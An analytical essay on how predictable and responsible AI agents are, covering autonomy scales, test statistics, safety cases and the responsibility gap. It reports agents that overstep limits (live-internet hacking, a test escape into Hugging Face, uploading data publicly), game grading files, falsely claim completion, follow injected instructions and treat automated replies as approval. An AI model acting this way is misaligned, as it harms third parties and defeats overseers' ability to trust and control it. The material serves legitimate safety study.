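In one task, the agent had to find the invented references in a bibliography. GLM-5.3-Flash passed all nine tests in each of three runs, but its method varied in ways the answers did not show. In the first two runs, it looked the references up in databases of academic publications. In the third, it also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo, and it made 32 uses of a command that it never used in the first two. The commands in the first two runs had a similarity of 0.67, but those in the third had a similarity of only 0.36 to either of them.

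Bühler and colleagues then looked at the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed every test. Two of them independently inspected the records and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations, or 18.2%. In eight, the agent had contacted online services without being asked to. In six, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it had read the files used to grade it, and in five it had explored its environment. Some combinations fell into more than one group. The three models differed considerably:

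| Model | Combinations that passed every test | With unrelated activity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40 | 2 (5%) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 21 | 3 (14%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27 | 11 (41%) |

The 18.2% is the share of tasks in which at least one of three runs showed such behaviour, so the share of runs could be as low as 6%. "Unrelated" is also a loose description of some of this behaviour. The DuckDuckGo search for references counted as unrequested network access, but the agent was presumably trying to do what the user had asked. Reading the grading files is more serious, because an agent that does so may pass the tests without being able to do the task.

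An agent can also break a rule to get around a small obstacle. Bühler and colleagues cite two cases that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. In one, an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded it to a public website without permission to get a web address it could cite. In the other, several agents had instructions to use only local files. When a fault kept them from opening each other's files, they passed a spreadsheet through a public file-sharing service. It would have been much harder to predict that these agents would publish the data than that they would finish their work.

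Agents are also hard to predict because they may act on instructions their user never gave. In a separate experiment, Bühler and colleagues put an instruction to run a harmful script into the guidance files for five tasks, and the agent carried out the harmful action in 18 of 25 runs. They deliberately chose an older model known to be vulnerable, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the rate doesn't describe agents in general. But the result shows that an observer may need to know what the agent will read as well as what the user typed.

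### Staying within limits

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, chat access, lasting memory and control of a virtual computer. Over two weeks, 20 researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it tried to protect a secret by disabling its email program, without properly checking that the secret was gone. Several agents reported that they had completed tasks when they hadn't. These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often they do, because the researchers were looking for failures and chose which ones to describe.

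The results for routine customer service are more reassuring. Rabanser and colleagues checked the τ-bench runs for violations, such as changing a booking without authorisation or failing to verify a customer's identity, and found the fewest in the newest models. The most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, and severe violations were rare. However, they used a language model to do the checking, and it may have made mistakes.

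The most worrying results come from tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes ten runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

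Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were all alike and independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%. But the rate differed greatly between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for one in 35, and the other five models for none in 44. The runs weren't independent either, because one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. The interval is therefore probably too narrow, even for this one test.

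AISI had deliberately made the conditions permissive by switching off the filters that normally block cyber misuse and allowing internet access so that the agents could download tools. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as impossible unless it went outside the intended scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

AISI knew the instructions, the goal and the tools, but wrote that the behaviour occurred "to an extent and severity we did not anticipate". It concluded that the agent was trying to complete its assigned task. Knowing the goal would have helped an observer predict that the agent would keep trying, but not that it would start deceiving strangers. Part of the difficulty was that nobody had fully specified the limits. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could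 not, but didn't specify how they were allowed to use the internet. To predict what an agent will do in such a case, an observer has to know whether it treats anything its instructions don't address as permitted.

AISI then built a simulation to study this kind of behaviour without involving real people. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks.

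Astra often asked for permission before acting, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply instructing it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Someone who judged the models by whether they asked first would have expected Astra to be the safest of the three.

We can't infer from these rates how often customers should expect such attacks. AISI had again switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block them. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised signs of a simulation. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have made it more likely to try something else.

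Tests of individual agents may also miss how they behave when many run together and can communicate. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped one of its internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

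### Why the rates disagree

OpenAI's own tests ranked its models in the opposite order to AISI's simulation. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take actions such as unauthorised transactions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one evaluation and that Astra never did.

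AISI has also measured how often models cheat in its hacking tests by taking actions that are out of scope or explicitly forbidden. AISI found that every model it tested for this tried to cheat at least sometimes, and that models did not reliably report it when asked. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives rates of 12.6% for Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The results for limits therefore vary widely, even for the same model:

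| Test | What counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | Any attempt to cheat | 12.6% | – | 7.8% (Mythos Preview) |
| AISI's runs with open internet | Unsanctioned action against real targets | 2.9% | – | 20.9% (Mythos 5) |
| OpenAI's evaluation | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% | – |
| AISI's simulation | Completing an out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% | – |

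The figures are compatible because the tests counted different things under different conditions. Astra might respect a clearly marked target in most tasks and still be more likely than Sol to attempt a long, elaborate attack when the permitted routes seem closed. It might also be better at completing such attacks, and AISI's figure for the simulation counts only completed ones. A forecaster who had seen only OpenAI's result would have expected Astra to behave better in the simulation too.

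In September 2026, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that researchers should report a failure rate with an exact description of the test, and not treat it as a property of the model alone. If developers change the prompt, tools or permissions, they should retest whatever the change affects. A low rate of overspending measured before the booking agent had the refund tool would not reliably predict how much it spends afterwards.

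AISI could calculate rates because it knew how many runs there had been. For agents in everyday use, the public usually hears about incidents without learning how many tasks the agents performed. Pan and colleagues illustrate this problem with data on self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo's cars left autonomous mode 224 times and Zoox's only 58 times, but Waymo's had driven much further. Per thousand miles, the rate was 0.083 for Waymo and 0.593 for Zoox, about seven times as high. Similarly, if a company reported that its booking agents had made two unauthorised purchases, its customers would need to know the total number of bookings to work out how often this happened.

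## How does each view of autonomy change the assessment of safety?

A company that knows how often its booking agents make unauthorised purchases still has to decide whether to let them run. The evidence it considers will depend on how it understands autonomy. If autonomy means working without supervision, the company will ask how closely people watch the agent. If it means having goals of one's own, the company will ask whether the agent has any or could acquire them. The company could also leave autonomy aside and measure what the agent does with the instructions and tools it will have. These approaches can lead to different conclusions about which of two agents is safer.

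### Grading an agent by its supervision

The booking agent could work at any of the five levels that Feng and colleagues define by the user's role.

| Level | User's role | The booking agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and searches, and the agent helps when she asks |
| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can edit its plan or take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks what she prefers; she can comment but may not be able to take over |
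| 4 | Approver | The agent does everything unless it needs a password or her consent |
| 5 | Observer | The agent books and pays; she can read its log or switch it off |

An agent that pays without asking is at level 5, but it drops to level 4 when the bank sends a security code to the user's phone.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* adapts a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At A.0, the system can do only what its principal (the person or system it works for) dictates. At A.1 it carries out a single task by itself, and at A.2 a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over. An A.3 system does most things independently but needs input on critical decisions. An A.4 system does everything by itself in certain circumstances, and an A.5 system does everything without any oversight. An agent that books journeys under £80 by itself and refers the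 rest to the user would be at A.4.

Neither scale measures what the agent can affect. Feng and colleagues' unsupervised calculator agent is at level 5, and it would stay at that level if the developer gave it access to the user's bank account. It could then lose all the user's money instead of only getting sums wrong. *Characterizing AI Agents* therefore has a separate scale for efficacy, which combines how much an agent can change with whether its surroundings are simulated, "mediated" (it acts through people) or physical. The booking agent is hard to place on this scale because it spends real money without acting through a person or handling objects. The paper presents the scale as initial guidance that needs refinement.

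Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence that autonomy and risk differ. Anthropic had its Claude model score the autonomy and risk of about a million tool requests from customers' agents on a scale of 1 to 10. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 and 4.4. A safety assessment based on autonomy alone would give more attention to the reminders. The scores are Claude's rough judgements, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test.

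A higher level of autonomy can also add little risk. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a level 4 agent that needs a simple approval to do so. The two carry similar risks if the user will approve anything, though a safety test might class the level 5 agent as more dangerous because it succeeds alone.

Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level by giving it tasks without help, then adding help until it succeeds often enough. The least help it needs determines its level. This seems to measure something other than autonomy as they define it, which depends on how much user involvement the developer designed in. A booking agent that consults its user about every journey, but would do just as well if she never replied, would pass the test without help and count as level 5.

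### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, draw a stronger conclusion from the idea that supervision makes agents safe. They reviewed AI products and research, and sorted the benefits and risks of agents by the values at stake, such as accuracy, efficiency and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy because the user has less to do, but they argue that risks to people grow as the user gives up control, because errors that a person might have caught lead to further errors. For example, a model that only selects a tool may pick the wrong one after misreading a date, while a model that arranges a whole trip may pick the wrong train, hotel and taxi.

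Mitchell and colleagues call an agent fully autonomous if it can write and run its own code beyond constraints people set in advance. Such an agent might override human control. For example, a booking agent with this freedom could rewrite the program that limits its spending. They think that semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk, and that nobody should develop fully autonomous ones.

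The top level of Mitchell and colleagues' scale differs from Feng and colleagues' level 5. A booking agent that can't write code is only a "multi-step agent" on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, even if nobody supervises it. A programming agent that writes and runs new code is at the top of that scale, though it arguably remains within constraints that people set if it runs the code inside a locked test environment. The difference matters because nearly half of the tool requests in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering.

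Feng and colleagues concede that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases, but describe two exceptions. If the information is too complex for the user to understand, her corrections may introduce mistakes the agent would have avoided. And if the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, its mistakes may not reach the outside world. If these exceptions hold, risk depends on what the agent can reach and how good its supervisor is, and giving up control would sometimes reduce risk. *Characterizing AI Agents* similarly allows for full autonomy if an agent's effects are wholly contained, its abilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend.

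Mitchell and colleagues could answer that a closed environment is itself a constraint, so an agent inside one is not fully autonomous in their sense, and that environments are not always as closed as their builders think. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be confined to a test. A user whose corrections make things worse can stop correcting the agent's steps and still keep the power to switch it off. The reply therefore weakens the general claim that risk grows whenever a user gives up control, but it does little to weaken the narrower claim that nobody should build an agent that can escape human control altogether.

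### Supervision in use

A level of autonomy describes what supervision an agent's design allows, but people may supervise it more or less than that. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic examined how people use Claude Code, its programming agent. The median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished or stopped because it needed something. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks greater ability is not the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent more and given it more ambitious work.

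By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People who had used it fewer than 50 times turned this off in about 20% of sessions, while those who had used it around 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

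That interpretation is plausible, but the figures don't show whether people step in at the right moments. Many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, users were correcting the agent or giving it missing technical information in 32% of cases, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% figure also holds for experienced users, they correct or inform the agent in only about 3% of its stretches of work. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Software is unusually easy to supervise in this way, since people can test a program before they release it. A user who notices the wrong train ticket only after the agent has paid for it may be too late to undo the mistake.

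The agent also limited its own independence by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic warns that the agent may not have been asking at the right times.

On the company's wider service, where customers build their own agents, 73% of tool requests appeared to have a person involved in some way. That figure is probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample.

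Anthropic concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action, since this would slow agents down without necessarily making them safer. It wants regulators to ask instead whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and so has an interest in fewer interruptions, but independent observers share its worry about approvals. The programmer Simon Willison argues that "confirmation fatigue is real", and that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, than about accidental damage. An approval step gives little protection against prompt injection if the user sees only a harmless-looking request to open a web page.

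### Looking for goals of the agent's own

An assessor who worries about motivational autonomy will care less about how often the user monitors the agent. Supervision can catch an agent's mistakes, but an agent with an aim of its own might behave well only while it is being watched. Feng and colleagues raise a related problem at level 4, where an agent whose aims differ from the user's might gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

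An agent that is only interpreting its instructions can easily seem to have a goal of its own. *Characterizing AI Agents* puts both the ability to generate goals without limit and the ability to interpret vague instructions at the top of its scale of goal complexity. But the booking agent already interprets vague instructions when it decides whether to buy a refundable ticket. Better evidence that an agent has its own goal would be a result that it keeps bringing about when its instructions give it no reason to.

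Suppose an assessor suspects that the agent favours low fares whatever the user wants. She gives it ten requests that say price doesn't matter, each with four equally suitable trains. If the agent has no such preference, it should choose the cheapest about 25% of the time. She estimates that if it does have one, it would do so about 70% of the time. It chooses the cheapest train seven times out of ten. The evidence favours a preference by a factor of

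(0.7 / 0.25)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.75)³ ≈ 86.

If she put the odds at 1 to 99 beforehand, they are now about 0.87 to 1, a probability of about 47%. With a different starting estimate, the same ten bookings could leave her nearly certain or still doubtful.

Even then, the agent might have a habit rather than a goal. GPT-OSS-20B went on collecting keys in a grid with no door to open, but it may just have associated keys with winning games. An assessor can test for this by making the agent's usual method fail. If the railway's website stops sorting trains by price, an agent with a habit of choosing the top result will start buying more expensive tickets, while an agent whose goal is low fares will compare the prices itself. It would be more worrying still if the agent tried to get round a correction, for example by splitting a journey into several tickets after the user had told it to stop economising.

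If training records show that developers rewarded the agent for cheating, there is also more reason to suspect that it will cheat later. Some models reveal an intention to cheat in their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls such a model more "monitorable" than one that leaves the intention out. But training that penalises bad reasoning might teach a model to hide that reasoning and keep the intention. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends not showing a model's reasoning to the automatic graders used in training.

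Whether an agent could acquire a goal depends partly on what it can change. If a booking agent has no lasting memory, any new aim it picks up disappears when the task ends. But if the developer lets it write notes to itself and treat them as instructions, it might write "always choose the lowest fare" after one cheap trip and follow that note for years, although no person told it to. An assessor can look for ways this could happen by checking which of the agent's outputs it later uses as instructions, and who reads them in between.

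An agent that passes all these checks may still do harm while pursuing its assigned goal. AISI concluded that the agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project did so to complete its assigned task. Conversely, an assistant who values honesty for her own reasons is safer because of that goal.

In 2025, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed avoiding the problem by building predictors with no goals of their own. Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate probabilities, but would not act. One use would be to check on agents such as the booking agent. Before the agent paid, the predictor, which would not share its goal of getting a ticket, would estimate the probability that the purchase would cause harm. Other software would block the payment if that probability was too high.

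One difficulty is that ordinary software can turn a predictor into an agent. Someone could repeatedly ask it which action is most likely to get the ticket and have a program carry out the answer. The predictor would still have no goals, but the combined system would behave as if it had one. The assessor also needs evidence that training has produced a predictor without preferences about the world, which is the kind of problem she had with the booking agent. It may be easier here, since a system that only estimates probabilities has fewer ways to act on a preference. But it could still skew its estimates, which would affect what happens if people act on them.

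### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the company runs the booking agent 300 times with the instructions and tools that customers will use, and it never breaks a limit. This doesn't show that the breach rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

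(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes 300 test runs without a breach, the 95% upper bound on its breach rate is about 1%, because an agent with that rate would have about a 5% chance of completing all 300 without one. Statisticians call this the rule of three, since the bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If customers then use the agent a million times, a breach rate at that bound would produce about 10,000 breaches.

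The real number may be much lower. An assessor who first treated every possible rate as equally likely would now expect 1 breach in 302 uses, or about 3,300 in a million. She would need about 300,000 clean runs to lower the upper bound to 10 breaches in a million. One breach in the original 300 runs would have raised the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound also depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 different requests, each repeated ten times, and whether the agent overspends depends entirely on the request. The repetitions then add no information, so the company has a sample of 30 and the upper bound is about 10%. Like entropy, the rule doesn't account for how bad a breach is.

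If the agent can recognise tests, even a very long record of safe behaviour may show only how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

### When the old sample no longer applies

The company now adds the tool that cancels tickets and claims refunds. None of the 300 runs shows what the agent does with it. Suppose the agent will use the new tool in 10% of bookings and behave as before in the rest. The old runs still limit the breach rate in the other 90% to about 1%, but the rate in the 10% could be anything up to 100%. The overall upper bound is therefore

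0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%.

The company can reduce this by testing the cases it knows least about. Thirty runs that all use the refund tool without a breach would put an upper bound of about 10% on the breach rate in those bookings, and lower the bound on the total rate to about 1.9%. Thirty more runs without the tool would hardly lower it. The bound on the total relies on both separate bounds holding, so its guaranteed confidence is 90% instead of 95%.

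This calculation assumes that the agent behaves as before when it doesn't use the tool, which may be false. Just having refunds in its list of tools could make the agent less careful about buying the right ticket, so the company should also repeat some of its old tests.

A new instruction raises a similar problem even if the model stays the same, because the instruction is part of the history the agent's policy responds to. If the company adds "don't bother the user with questions", every future booking will start from a history that the tests never included. An agent that used to ask about fares above £80 may now guess. An update to the model changes the policy itself, so all 300 runs tested a different agent. They may still be a reasonable guide to the new one, but the rule of three doesn't guarantee that.

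Feng and colleagues include retesting in their proposal for autonomy certificates. An independent body, such as a government institute, would certify the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A change to any of these could invalidate the certificate. In their example, an agent that gains a tool for altering a database may need the user's approval in situations that never arose before. The proposal would allow a quicker review for minor updates, but it may be hard to tell in advance which updates are minor, since even a customer's choice of "cancel" or "end" can determine whether some agents succeed.

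### Safety cases

A safety case connects such evidence to a decision. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For the booking agent, the main claim might be that fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 will break a limit and that no breach will cost more than £80. Clean test runs would support the first part, though 300 would be far too few. A payment tool that rejects larger amounts would support the second, as long as the agent could pay only once. The context would include the model version, the instructions and the three tools, so anyone who added a fourth tool would have to show that the argument still held.

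OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, applies the idea before a model is finished. It calls for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI aspires for this documentation to amount to a safety case, but says such cases are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings unexpected complexity.

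The guidelines cover how developers train, confine and monitor the model. Developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, attack their own test environments to find ways out, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds beyond which a run may not go ahead. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese article on the post, somebody outside the training team would look for flaws in the argument and write a dissenting report, and the team would have to respond. Each senior reviewer could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, the run would pause automatically. OpenAI would also need a plan for pausing all affected runs if a newly discovered problem might invalidate the case.

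The September guidelines apply only to this kind of training, not to the use of finished models. OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases and that it reviews both the model and its safeguards before each stage of wider access. During training, when the company is less certain how a model will behave, it relies more on confinement and monitoring. Once a model has wider access, its own tendencies and the controls around it become more important. Each of the company's main questions therefore matters, since an outside check can compensate for doubts about a model's goals, and good evidence about its conduct can justify a lighter check. But this is OpenAI's account of its own procedures, and the effect of a veto depends on how willing the reviewers are to use it.

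### Three booking agents

Suppose a company can choose between three booking systems. The first asks the user to approve every purchase and has a lasting memory in which it writes instructions to itself. It had no failures in 300 test runs. The second pays without asking, up to a limit of £80, and keeps no memory. It slightly favours low fares, but had no failures in 30,000 runs. The third is a fixed script that gives the user ten minutes to cancel. It overspent in 6 of 300 runs because it sometimes mistakes a return fare for a single. The company ran all the tests without a user to catch mistakes.

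| What the assessor looks at | Safest | Middle | Least safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Asking agent | Script | Capped agent |
| Goals of its own | Script | Capped agent | Asking agent |
| Tested conduct | Capped agent (at most about 0.01%) | Asking agent (at most about 1%) | Script (about 2%) |

For ordinary bookings, the capped agent looks best. Over 100,000 bookings, the test results allow for about 10 breaches by this agent. The asking agent might attempt up to 1,000, and 200 would get through if users caught four out of five. The script would overspend about 2,000 times, and about 1,000 of those purchases would remain even if users cancelled half.

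If the company gives all three systems the refund tool, it can no longer rely on this comparison. The £80 limit applies only to payments, so it wouldn't stop the capped agent from cancelling a ticket the user needs, and none of the 30,000 runs shows whether the agent would do that. The asking agent needs approval for purchases but not for cancellations. The script can't use the tool until a programmer rewrites it. Until the company retests the two agents, only the script's record still applies, and the script overspends on about 2% of bookings.

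## Who is responsible for what nobody predicted?

Suppose the company gives its refund tool to the agent with the £80 limit without testing the agent again. One morning, the agent cancels a user's ticket to Leeds to buy a cheaper one, but the train fills up before the agent pays, and the user misses her meeting. She never asked for a cheaper ticket, the developer had not thought of this, and the company had 30,000 clean test runs. All three could say they had no idea it would happen.

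Philosophers traditionally set two conditions for moral responsibility, control and knowledge. Both go back to Aristotle, who held that people do not act voluntarily under compulsion or through ignorance. A passenger who falls on someone when a bus brakes hard is not to blame for the bruise, because he could not control the fall. A host is also not to blame for serving peanuts to a guest who never mentioned an allergy, because she did not know about it. But ignorance excuses people only if they are not to blame for being ignorant. If the guest had told her about the allergy and she had not bothered to listen, she would have no excuse.

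"Responsible" also has weaker senses. The agent caused the user to miss her meeting, and the company may owe her a refund even if nobody did anything wrong. The dispute about artificial agents is mainly about whether it would be fair to blame anyone for what they do.

### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines would cause harm for which nobody meets the traditional conditions for responsibility. He thought that a machine's operating manual normally divides responsibility between the manufacturer and the operator. The manual specifies what the machine will do, which allows the operator to control it. Even a candle has an implicit manual: if it burns normally and sets fire to the house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. But no manual can specify the behaviour of a machine that changes its own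 rules while people are using it.

One of his examples is a group of lifts that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error. The lifts leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually approach the minimum, but not how long a particular passenger will wait. It can't remove the errors either, because the system learns by making them.

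One can set out the argument as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and this requires being able to predict its behaviour.
2. A machine that learns during use changes the rules it acts on, in response to its surroundings.
3. Its manufacturer, programmer and operator therefore cannot predict what it will do in a particular situation.
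4. So none of them is responsible for what it does there.
5. The machine is not responsible either.
6. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias leaves the claim about the machine largely implicit. He accepts that some ordinary accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars rover into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. But he expected learning machines to widen the responsibility gap, and he didn't think people would give them up, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

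The premise about learning fits current agents only partly. The booking agent's language model doesn't change while it works, so an engineer can run a copy of it on the same request. An agent that keeps a memory of past trips is more like the lifts. But Matthias also regarded neural networks as black boxes even after training, because testing is the only way to find out what they have learned. That applies to the booking agent with or without a memory.

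### Knowing the rate but not the act

Responsibility probably doesn't require being able to predict a particular event. A man who bets his rent on roulette can't predict where the ball will land, but he is responsible for losing the money because he knew what he might lose and roughly how likely that was. Similarly, a company that uses an agent for 10,000 bookings, knowing that it overspends on about one in 1,000, has accepted the risk of overspending on about ten, even though it can't predict which.

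Matthias considered this reply in a footnote. He granted that people can predict learning machines statistically, but he said that a fact such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't help to settle who is responsible. He is right that it isn't a guarantee, but people can be responsible for taking a risk without knowing what will happen, as when someone drives with worn brakes. In another footnote, Matthias allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the elevators without a proper warning, though he called this a different point. It seems to be the important one, since the manufacturer chose to sell the elevators.

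Suppose each of the company's ten breaches is a £212 ticket bought despite an £80 limit, so customers lose £1,320 in total. A price check costing a penny per booking would have cost £100 and stopped nine of the ten breaches, saving about £1,188. The company is to blame for leaving out the check, even though nobody can say which nine breaches it would have stopped. If the check had cost £5 per booking, or £50,000 in all, the company would not have been wrong to leave it out, though it would still owe the ten customers compensation.

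It also matters who accepted the risk. Customers share in the decision to use the agent if the company tells them how often it overspends, but not if it hides the figure. Matthias describes a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its programmers made it err towards false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. He thinks it is unfair to blame the programmers for a false alarm if they made the program's limitations clear, since society has decided that the benefits outweigh the risks. But a patient who wrongly believes for a month that she has cancer may have had no say in that decision.

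The reply is weaker when nobody knows how often a harm will occur, or even what kind of harm to expect. The company had no breach rate for the refund tool, and AISI did not anticipate how badly its agents would behave on the open internet. But people can know that they lack this information. The company knew that none of its tests covered refunds, and a careful company would have tested them before letting the agent cancel real tickets. It is at fault for not knowing what the agent would do, much like the host who didn't listen to her guest.

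Some harms would not have been foreseen even with reasonable care. Bridges and medicines sometimes cause such harms too, and people call them accidents. Matthias could answer that learning machines will cause many more of them. He may be right, but that depends on how well people learn to test and contain these machines, and no one can determine that from his argument alone.

### A weapon with ends of its own

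In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) gave a version of the argument that relies less on prediction. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It identified them correctly. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or bombed them to frighten the soldiers who were watching. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

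Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned the military that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. He also argues that a more autonomous weapon can make more choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged, and compares them to parents whose children have left home. An officer who fires long-range artillery accepts the risk that some shells will miss, but Sparrow thinks the commanding officer can't be responsible for the deaths if the weapon really chooses its own targets. People couldn't hold the machine responsible either, because they couldn't punish it unless it could suffer in a way that they would regret if it turned out to be innocent. He concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

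Sparrow and Matthias mean different things by autonomy. Matthias is concerned with machines that learn and act without supervision, and so become hard to predict. Sparrow says that if autonomy were only a matter of unpredictability, the comparison with artillery might hold and the officer would be responsible. For him, an autonomous agent acts on its own ends, which is closer to motivational autonomy, and such an agent could be fairly predictable. His example is a child soldier, who may be a more reliable way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, though the commander doesn't fully control what the child does. So knowing how often the aircraft commits war crimes would not answer Sparrow's objection.

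The weakest part of Sparrow's argument is the claim that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. A hired killer acts on his own ends, but the man who hired him is also responsible for the murder. Sparrow might say that this man intended the death, whereas the officer didn't intend a war crime. But someone who lets a fierce dog loose in a playground is to blame for the bites even if he hoped there wouldn't be any, and even though the dog has ends of its own and can't deserve blame.

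Sparrow argues that holding the officer responsible would be unfair because he couldn't control the weapon's decisions. That is a good defence if nobody told him what the weapon might do, or if he had no other way to carry out his orders. In those cases, the people who supplied the weapon or gave the orders bear more of the responsibility. If he knew the weapon might kill prisoners and could have used something else, the defence is poor.

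Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance. They call this "blank check" responsibility. It would give the victims' families someone to hold to account and give that person a strong reason to be careful. It is less clear that blaming that person would be fair, since agreeing to take the blame for something doesn't make it your fault.

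Sparrow compared the weapons of 2007 to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument is about machines with ends of their own, and none of the recent incidents involving AI agents clearly involves such a machine. Even AISI's most serious case seems to have been an alarming use of executive autonomy, so the people who set the task and opened the internet connection are in much the same position as an officer using artillery.

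### Control without predicting every step

The debate about autonomous weapons produced the principle that humans should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of lethal force. Many governments and scholars supported it without saying exactly what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to define it in a way that engineers could use.

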